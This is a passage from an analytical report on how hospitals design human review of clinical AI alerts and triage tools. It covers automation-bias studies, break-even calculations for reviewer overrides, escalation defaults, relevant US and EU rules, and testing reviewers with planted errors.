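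The hospital can reduce that loss by keeping patients visible after a nurse dismisses an alert. The first version of Sepsis Watch let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours. Duke replaced this with a list of screened patients, which kept everyone visible. A nurse who has dismissed an alert can then notice if the patient gets worse.

The reviewer also needs enough authority to disagree with the tool and with colleagues. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns scientific research, approval is substantive only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the reviewer may be blamed for outcomes they did not control. A hospital should let any reviewer reject a recommendation without a manager's permission. Utah's draft would also stop hospitals from requiring employees to use a tool as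 a condition of employment.

Nurses who confirm alerts need a way to get true alerts acted on, as well as the authority to reject false ones. One Duke nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that it would be hard to press emergency doctors to start antibiotics, because the doctors did not know the nurses or understand their role. A nurse in that position can do little when a doctor ignores a true alert. The hospital should give her a senior doctor to call and make clear that calling is part of the job.

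### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

At a triage desk, the nurse can enter an urgency level before seeing the tool's suggestion, then decide which to use if the two differ. This keeps the tool from influencing her first judgement, although we need the next section's evidence on reviewers' accuracy to tell how much that helps. The hospital can also use the record of both steps to check how often the tool changed a nurse's mind and whether the change was right.

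The main objection to a second look is the extra time it takes. If each one takes 30 seconds and the nurse sees 15 patients an hour, that adds up to seven or eight minutes an hour. The hospital could limit the second look to cases where the nurse and the tool disagree, since there is nothing to reconsider when they agree.

Judging a case before seeing the tool's answer is harder with alerts, because the alert itself reveals that answer. A nurse who gets a call about possible sepsis already knows the tool has flagged the patient. She can still read the notes and examine the patient before looking at the score, but this protects her judgement less than making an assessment before any alert.

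Asking staff to judge before they see the AI's output may also have a legal advantage. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a malpractice case against a radiologist. About 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A real court may decide differently, but a hospital that asks staff to judge first should record that they did.

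### What the reviewer sees

Duke's newer tool sends a page with the patient's record number, bed, risk category and the time of the prediction. This is enough to find the patient but not to judge the alert. DIHI is considering adding signs that might explain why the patient is deteriorating.

The explanation may matter less than it seems. Sendak and colleagues gave it low priority because sepsis has many causes and the initial treatment is largely the same for all of them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. When the Duke nurses reviewed a case, they read the patient's main complaint, history, laboratory results and vital signs, and above all the emergency staff's notes.

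A useful alert would therefore help the reviewer check the patient rather than defend the score. For a patient in setting A, it might show:

- the latest vital signs and how they have changed
- the time of each result and any important result that is missing
- whether anyone has already ordered cultures or antibiotics
- how often such alerts are right, which is about one in six.

The missing results matter because a gap in the record can look reassuring. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they felt uncomfortable judging high-risk patients with little information and often waited for more before calling the doctor. If the score relies on a blood pressure reading from two hours ago, the first step should be to measure it again.

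Hospitals may find it harder to get some of this information from vendors. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified US record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. A hospital can still ask for those details in its contract.

### Reasons for accepting and rejecting

Many systems require clinicians to explain why they rejected a recommendation but let them accept it with one click, which makes accepting easier. In setting A, this also adds work to the response that is usually correct, because 970 of the 1,150 alerts are false. If a written reason takes 30 seconds, explaining every correct rejection takes about eight hours a month, compared with an hour and a half for every correct acceptance.

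Asking for no reasons would save that time but leave the hospital with little to learn from. Wu and colleagues, who designed the ClinGuard controls for AI agents, point out that human review often leaves no structured record of the reviewer's reasons. A list of rejections without reasons cannot show whether the tool was wrong, the doctor had already acted or the alert went to the wrong person.

The best compromise is probably to require the same small effort whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the tool. The reviewer could choose from a short list of options, such as "infection likely" or "another cause explains the signs". The hospital could require a written sentence only for decisions that would be hard to reverse, whether or not they agree with the tool. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) similarly proposes adding deliberate friction at high-risk points while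 software prepares low-risk work for review.

Fear of blame can also discourage rejections. Some emergency doctors at Duke initially worried that they would be sued if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who later developed sepsis. Their concern had some basis. In another mock-jury experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read different versions of a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI, 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A hospital can protect its staff somewhat by storing the tool's known false-alert rate with each decision.

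### Confirming only the riskier direction

The confirmation requirement can depend on the recommendation. A hospital could let a triage tool raise a patient's urgency immediately but require a nurse to approve any reduction. It could also require a nurse's approval for discharges and refusals of intensive-care beds, where a mistake may leave a patient without help.

*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a way to decide which actions need the most protection. The paper concerns software that controls physical actions, such as lifting a patient, and argues that a system's authority should depend on how well people can recover from its failures. Recovery depends on whether staff can notice, interrupt, and reverse or compensate for a failure, and on whether its consequences are limited.

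Most wrong increases in urgency do well on this test because a clinician soon sees the patient and notices that the case is less urgent. A wrong discharge does badly because the patient deteriorates at home, where no one may notice. Wu and colleagues take a similar approach to orders, keeping high-risk ones as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

But if nobody checks increases in urgency, a tool that over-triages will gradually fill the urgent queue with patients who do not belong there, and those who do will wait longer. The hospital should limit how many automatic increases it accepts in an hour and have a nurse review them soon afterwards.

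### A confirmation queue that delays urgent patients

Suppose 15 patients an hour arrive at an emergency department between 18:00 and 22:00. Everyone starts at urgency level 3. The tool suggests a level within seconds, but the hospital requires a senior nurse to confirm every suggestion, in order of arrival, before it takes effect. Each confirmation takes five minutes, so she can confirm 12 an hour, and the backlog grows by three patients every hour.

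At 21:00, a man arrives with a fever and confusion. The tool suggests level 2. Nine patients are ahead of him in the confirmation queue, so the nurse reaches him after 45 minutes and takes another five to agree with the tool. The confirmation step, which was meant to protect him, has kept him at level 3 for 50 minutes.

Now suppose three of the 15 hourly suggestions are for level 1 or 2, seven are for level 3 and five are for level 4 or 5. The hospital changes the rule so that suggestions for level 1 or 2 take effect immediately, and only those for level 4 or 5 need confirmation. Patients with a level 4 or 5 suggestion stay at level 3 until the nurse agrees to lower their urgency.

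| | Confirm every suggestion | Confirm only reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Required confirmations per hour | 15 | 5 |
| Nurse's time needed per hour | 75 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Delay before the man reaches level 2 | 50 minutes | None |
| Effect if the nurse is away for 30 minutes | Everyone in the queue waits 30 minutes longer | Two or three patients stay at level 3 for longer |

The new rule removes a protection for patients who need level 2 but whom the tool wrongly places at level 3, because the nurse no longer has to confirm level 3 suggestions. But it also frees 35 minutes of her hour, just enough to look at all seven level 3 patients without delaying anyone. She would have no time to spare, so on a busy evening she should start with those whose vital signs are worst.

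A hospital that requires a nurse to confirm every suggestion could at least sort the queue by suggested urgency. The man would then wait only for the current confirmation and any other urgent cases. This would work well while the nurse was at the desk, but if she had to leave, even the most urgent suggestion would go unconfirmed until she returned.

### When nobody answers

Every confirmation step needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer does not respond. The default should be the action that does less harm if it turns out to be wrong.

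| Decision awaiting an answer | Default after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Lower a patient's urgency | Keep the higher level |
| Discharge a patient | Keep the patient in hospital |
| Refuse an intensive-care bed | Keep the request open and call a senior doctor |
| Respond to a sepsis alert | Page a second nurse to check the patient |
| Investigate a family after a child-welfare call | Send the case to a supervisor |

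The default for the sepsis alert is a check rather than antibiotics, because a check is easy to stop and does little harm. Neither an investigation nor inaction is clearly safer for the child-welfare call, so the only possible default is to find another person quickly.

The deadline depends on how much warning the tool gives. Kaiser's three hours are reasonable for an alert that looks 12 hours ahead. They would be too long for version 2 of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, where the median warning before sepsis was between 1.4 and 4.5 hours, depending on the definition. With so little warning, a hospital might page a second nurse after 15 minutes and the nurse in charge after 30.

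Escalation can fail if everyone on the list is busy with the same emergency, so the backup should work elsewhere, as Kaiser's remote nurses do. In Wu and colleagues' design, every process must have a named owner and an escalation route, and unresolved uncertainty never counts as approval.

A default that changes a patient's care without anyone making a new decision also delegates a little authority to the software. The hospital should approve the default in advance, test it during the silent trial and log each use. If Utah's draft became law, software that takes a clinical action before a provider reviews that action could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. This requirement might apply to automatic increases in urgency, but probably not to paging a second nurse.

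### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage and prioritising emergency calls among the high-risk uses of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

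Article 14 requires someone to confirm each output only for remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore let a triage tool raise a patient's urgency level automatically and still comply, as long as staff could supervise the tool and reverse its decisions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, including triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Hospitals should check the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on the delay. With or without it, a hospital that signs a five-year contract now will still be using the tool when the duties apply.

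The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains when software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This condition concerns what the software is meant to do and what it shows its users, so a hospital cannot meet it simply by adding a confirmation button.

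The 2026 version of the guidance is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Urgent decisions, such as those prompted by sepsis alerts, remain a problem because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for the advice. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, but a new tool with the same opaque model might have more difficulty. The guidance is not legally binding and does not cover how hospitals should organise their reviews.

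US rules on insurance coverage come closest to requiring human confirmation of individual decisions, though mostly for denials. Under federal rules for Medicare Advantage, Medicare's private plans, a physician or another suitable professional must review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said that plans may use algorithms to assist with these decisions but must consider each patient's circumstances. It later proposed more specific rules on AI but did not adopt them in its final rule for 2026.

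Several states go further. Since January 2025, California has prohibited health plans from using AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and has reserved those decisions for licensed professionals. Texas has restricted automated denials since September 2025. Under these rules, software may still be able to approve a request by itself, just as a triage tool can be allowed to raise urgency but not lower it.

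A doctor who has to decide hundreds of denials in a day may satisfy a requirement for a professional's decision without examining any of them properly. Utah's draft would not count reviews by clinicians who have too many outputs to check or too little time, although it sets no number for either. The draft is still a proposal for the 2027 legislative session, and the office that wrote it describes it as "not set in stone".

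## How often reviewers catch the tool's errors

A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority to reject a recommendation, as Utah's draft requires, can still make decisions worse. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, the review corrects 40 errors but introduces 45 new ones (5% of 900), so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 105.

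### The break-even point

Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. For a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one, review reduces the number of errors when:

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *f*, or *c* / *f* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

Overrides fix more errors than they introduce only if more than half of them are correct. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer therefore has to reject wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of right ones. In the example, the rate is only eight times as high, and 40 of the 85 overrides are correct.

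The required ratio rises as the tool improves, so a reviewer who helps with a poor tool can do harm with a good one:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The conclusion can change if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If following a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the 40 corrections in the middle row outweigh the 45 new errors. With sepsis alerts, dismissing a true alert does more harm than acting on a false one. The nurse who filters setting A's alerts for the doctors dismisses 679 false alerts and 18 true ones. If every alert would otherwise lead to antibiotics, her review is worthwhile unless a missed case is more than about 38 times as harmful as an unnecessary course.

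With more than two options, *c* should count only changes to the correct answer. A nurse who rejects level 4 for a patient who needs level 2 may choose level 3, which is still wrong.

### Wrong advice in experiments

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool raised no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which they ignore a good tool after seeing it fail. Errors of commission lower *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*. Errors of omission don't appear in the formula because there is no alert to review.

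*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment on errors of commission, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced were wrong more often than right. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product.

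Training in AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was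 probably larger still.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of giving people wrong information. A misleading textbook or a mistaken colleague might have done the same damage. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from another source. It shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none, because no group worked without ChatGPT.

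Other experiments did include that comparison. McKnight's Senior Living describes one in which clinicians' baseline accuracy in diagnosing three conditions was 73.0%. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased model's predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the baseline.

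The right remedy for a hospital depends on why people follow the tool's wrong advice. If they trust AI advice too readily because it comes from a machine, a warning or a better screen design may help. If wrong information misleads them whatever its source, they need independent information about the patient or a tool that is wrong less often.

A second trial by the same group tested a remedy that combines the two. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95%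 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call the cues a behavioural nudge, but the case ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The physicians therefore got a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, and the trial did not separate the two effects. Such ratings will also work less well on natural errors if the rating models tend to make the same errors as the tool. They are unlikely to share errors that researchers write into a recommendation.

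### The intensive-care simulation

The most realistic of these experiments, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

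The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who would have asked for a senior opinion. By the break-even formula, review at these rates reduces errors only if more than about 26% of recommendations are unsafe. If 100 in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians would stop 83 of them, along with 261 of the 900 safe ones.

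That calculation understates how well the physicians did, because stopping a safe dose is not necessarily an error. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, and the physicians' initial prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so the dose that replaced the tool's may have been just as good. The 83%, however, is probably higher than it would be in real use. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing, which they acknowledge could overestimate how often physicians would intervene. The physicians were also under no time pressure.

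Eye-tracking, which worked for half the physicians, showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but not at the explanations on it. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong, so they may have recognised a strange dose because they had already chosen a dose themselves. A smaller error would not stand out in this way.

Colleagues can also persuade physicians to reverse a correct override. After one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), which is a good reason to have a senior doctor available.

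Choosing a dose before seeing the advice may have protected the physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. This supports asking triage nurses to enter an urgency level before they see the tool's recommendation, though it does not show how many more errors they would catch in a busy department.

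### Reviewers at work

Levin and colleagues studied the triage tool at three emergency departments, using records of 174,648 visits. Nurses who agreed with the tool more often outperformed the tool alone, and those who agreed less often did worse than it. This does not show that nurses would do better by agreeing more, because nobody assigned them at random to agree or disagree, and the same pattern can appear when the tool has no influence on anyone.

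Suppose a tool is right about 85% of patients in a yes-or-no decision. One nurse is right about 90% and another about 70%, and both ignore the tool. If their errors are independent of the tool's, the better nurse agrees with it 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15) and the weaker one 64% of the time. The better nurse agrees more often only because accurate judges tend to reach the same answer. Telling both nurses to agree more would help the weaker one but not the better one, who is already more accurate than the tool. Nurses who work nights or see more complicated patients might also disagree with the tool more and make more errors. To find out what the tool adds, the hospital would have to show nurses the tool's suggestion on a random selection of visits and hide it on the rest.

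At six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, nurses' judgement did not measurably improve a model's predictions. For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 574 triage nurses predict whether patients would need admission across 46,912 visits.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| Model, threshold of 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% |
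| Model, threshold of 50% | 86.7% | Not compared here |
| Model at 50% combined with the nurse's vote | 86.2% | Not compared here |

This is weaker evidence against human review than it looks. The nurses were not reviewing the model's predictions. The model also used their triage notes and the urgency level they had assigned, so its predictions already reflected much of their judgement. The method of combining votes was crude too. It predicted admission only if more than half of the votes favoured it, so when the nurse and the model had one vote each, the nurse could cancel a predicted admission but not add one. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt confident. A fairer test would give more weight to nurses' votes when they felt confident.

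### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether reviewers notice wrong scores. The county's tool gives each call about possible child abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. It labels cases with the highest predicted risk as mandatory investigations, which call screeners can close only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the live system wrongly read some of the records as zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch and compared them with what the screeners did.

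The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15% of the rest, which suggests that the screeners chose well.

The reviewers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and a little under 34% of the right ones, a real but small difference. This would fail the break-even test by a wide margin if every rejection of a right label were a mistake, but some were not. A family can be at high risk and still not need another investigation, perhaps because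 it has just had one.

Randomly assigning faulty scores would have been unethical, so the study is retrospective, and it measures correctness against the tool's own repaired score. Conditions also favoured the screeners, who could still see the true records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The screeners seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the software was broken, so a hospital should not count on overrides alone to reveal a fault.

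### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which they mostly cannot do. Judges often override recommendations to release defendants, especially Black defendants, which raises detention rates. Police officers in London believed that facial-recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more.

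Second, Green argues that these policies make faulty tools acceptable. An agency that doubts its algorithm can adopt it anyway and cite the person who checks it as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. Yet he and the vendor had chosen the system, and by his own account it was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that if a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

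The best reply to the first argument is that people can sometimes do what Green doubts. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and a later randomised trial adds another. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection teams in another US county a risk score for a random selection of cases, with a total sample of 4,681. The children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to estimate this statistically because letting the tool decide by itself was legally and practically impossible.

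The trial's conditions were unusually good for catching errors. About five social workers discussed each case together, they had information that the tool lacked, and they could choose whether to consult the score. A nurse working alone at a triage desk has less help. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew attention to changes in the family's circumstances, so the workers used it as a prompt for their own judgement instead of checking whether it was right.

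Other researchers accept much of Green's criticism but ask when oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes judging it by whether it reduces risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A policy that only gives a triage nurse the authority to change the urgency level meets just the first requirement. The nurse would also need to know the patient and the tool's weaknesses, be alert enough to use that knowledge, and care more about the patient than about clearing the queue.

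*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too general, but the evidence does not justify assuming that they can. His proposal follows from this uncertainty. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to show that its staff can perform the oversight it promises, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. The argument about blame holds even if reviewers turn out to be good at catching errors, because managers still choose the tool.

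### When the tool is better than the reviewer

Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 800, and their errors are independent. The reviewer disagrees with the tool 230 times and is right in only 40 of those. A reviewer who always insists on their own answer therefore increases errors from 50 to 200.

Berthold (2024) reported in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* that a language model was as good as a physician at picking the more urgent of two emergency patients. In Wong and Wong's 2026 test in Hong Kong, the improved language model left 6 of the seriously ill patients out of the high-urgency group, while the triage nurses left out 13. If those nurses had reviewed the model's ratings and always substituted their own, the number of missed patients would have more than doubled.

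Access to a more accurate model does not by itself improve a doctor's diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, and that those with GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The physicians must often have failed to obtain or accept a correct answer that the model could have given, which is the opposite of automation bias.

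GPT-4 is now old, and people may have learned to use such models better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians receive training or work more collaboratively with the model. But as models improve, a smaller share of overrides will be correct unless reviewers change when they override.

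Confirmation can still help in these conditions if the hospital narrows the reviewer's job, for example by letting the reviewer change decisions only in the safer direction. If the Hong Kong department had used the more urgent of the nurse's and the model's ratings, it would have missed at most the 6 patients whom the model missed, and fewer if the nurses had caught any of them. Over-triage would have increased, though, because every patient whom either the nurse or the model overrated would have joined the urgent queue.

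Another is to ask for an override only when the reviewer knows something the tool does not. For example, a nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the note may not mention. Reviewers may also be more consistent than the tool when a note is oddly written, as the physicians were in the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues.

The remaining argument for routine confirmation is that it protects against a broken tool. The reviewer from the start of this section catches 40% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones. If the tool is normally wrong 2% of the time, that reviewer adds a net 41 errors per 1,000 cases. If a fault makes half the recommendations wrong, the same reviewer removes a net 175. Routine confirmation therefore reduces errors overall only if the tool is broken at least about a fifth of the time. A hospital with a very accurate tool would do better to monitor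 the tool's inputs and outputs for faults than to make someone confirm every case.

### Why the override rate says little

Hospitals can easily count how often staff override a tool, but the count does not tell them whether the overrides were right. Three reviewers could each override 85 of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Errors after review |
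|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| The reviewer from the first example | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Rejects at random | 9 | 76 | 167 |

Some regulators treat a low override rate as a warning sign. Green describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer who never overrides the tool deserves a closer look. But requiring a minimum override rate would push staff to reject good recommendations, which would do more harm the better the tool is.

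Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. Armstrong et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, found that nurses at a community hospital predicted admission with 85.8% accuracy, but their sensitivity was only 36.6% and their specificity was 93.7%. These figures imply that the hospital admitted about 14% of the patients, so predicting that every patient would go home would have been about 86% accurate.

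Reviewing past overrides and deciding which were correct is better, but one senior doctor's opinion is a poor standard because experts may disagree. In a pilot study for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged the same 50 suspected errors in hospital decisions. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether the decision was unacceptable was 0.04.

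### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by planting errors whose correct answers it already knows. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol of this kind for scientific work, in which the tester establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy and introduces one known error. Its use in patient care would need separate validation with clinical cases. A version for a triage tool might look like this:

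1. Clinicians choose past visits with a clear answer, and at least two of them agree on the right urgency level without seeing the tool's suggestion.
2. The test team replaces the suggestion with a wrong one in some of the cases, copying the kinds of mistake that the tool made in its silent trial.
3. Nurses review all the cases on their normal screen, with the usual time limit and interruptions.
4. The team counts the wrong suggestions that nurses corrected and the right ones that they rejected.
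5. The same nurses judge a comparable set of cases without the tool.

The hospital needs the last step to learn whether nurse and tool together do better than either alone. Every step uses past cases, so no planted error can reach a patient.

The errors used to test reviewers should include missing information as well as wrong statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a triage summary that omits a patient's blood-thinning drug contains nothing to alert the nurse to the omission. Litvak did not measure false positives. A hospital must measure them, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

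Suppose 25 nurses review 20 cases each, with four planted errors per nurse. They correct 40 of the 100 errors and reject 20 of the 400 right suggestions. As in the first example, *c* / *f* is 8, but its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the hospital needs a ratio above 9 and cannot tell whether its ratio is that high. A test of this size can identify a very good or very bad review process, but a borderline one needs several times as many cases. The test gives almost no information about individual nurses, because one who catches 40% of errors on average has a 13% chance of missing all four.

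Planting errors also makes them more common than they are in practice. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists check images of pills with an AI tool's help. The tool was 98.46% accurate, so each pharmacist would have seen only one or two errors in 100 checks. The researchers therefore oversampled its errors, which lowered its accuracy in the experiment to 79%.

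The break-even calculation has to use the tool's real error rate. At 79% accuracy, a reviewer needs to reject wrong advice about four times as often as right advice. At 98.46%, the reviewer needs to reject it about 64 times as often. Reviewers who see an error in every fifth case may become more suspicious than they are at work, which would raise both *c* and *f*. The hospital can check for this by giving some nurses far fewer planted errors, although it will then need many more reviews to include enough errors.

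*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. A hospital could randomly assign its nurses to the same two conditions. If the nurses told to look for errors catch many more, the others knew enough to find them but were not looking, and a change to the screen or the workload may help. If both groups miss the same errors, the nurses probably lack the necessary information or expertise, and asking them to be more careful will not protect patients.

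## Measuring whether the alerts improve patient outcomes

Tests with planted errors can measure how well nurses catch the tool's mistakes, but not whether the tool improves patient outcomes. In setting A, the tool flags 180 septic patients a month. Suppose doctors are already treating half of them. Of the other 90, the reviewing nurse forwards the alerts for 81, and 54 get antibiotics earlier as a result. If earlier treatment lowers those patients' risk of death from 15% to 12%, the tool prevents one or two deaths a month among 10,000 encounters. If doctors were already treating 170 of the 180, a tool with the same AUROC, calibration and reviewers would prevent about one death every six months.

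*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should evaluate a prediction tool as they would a treatment. The tool changes what staff do, and hospitals need to know whether patients do better or worse as a result than they would have without it.

Few studies measure whether alerts improve patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, three of which examined the effects of using the alert. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials across medicine, and 81% had a favourable main result. But more than half of the trials measured diagnostic performance, such as how many polyps a doctor found, and Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely.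 The median trial had 359 patients. On wards where 3% of patients die, a trial of that size would have about 11 deaths, far too few to detect a realistic reduction in deaths.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts were confirmed

TREWS is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. In an evaluation covering 469,419 encounters, it generated 31,591 alerts, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of the alerts, and of 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed.
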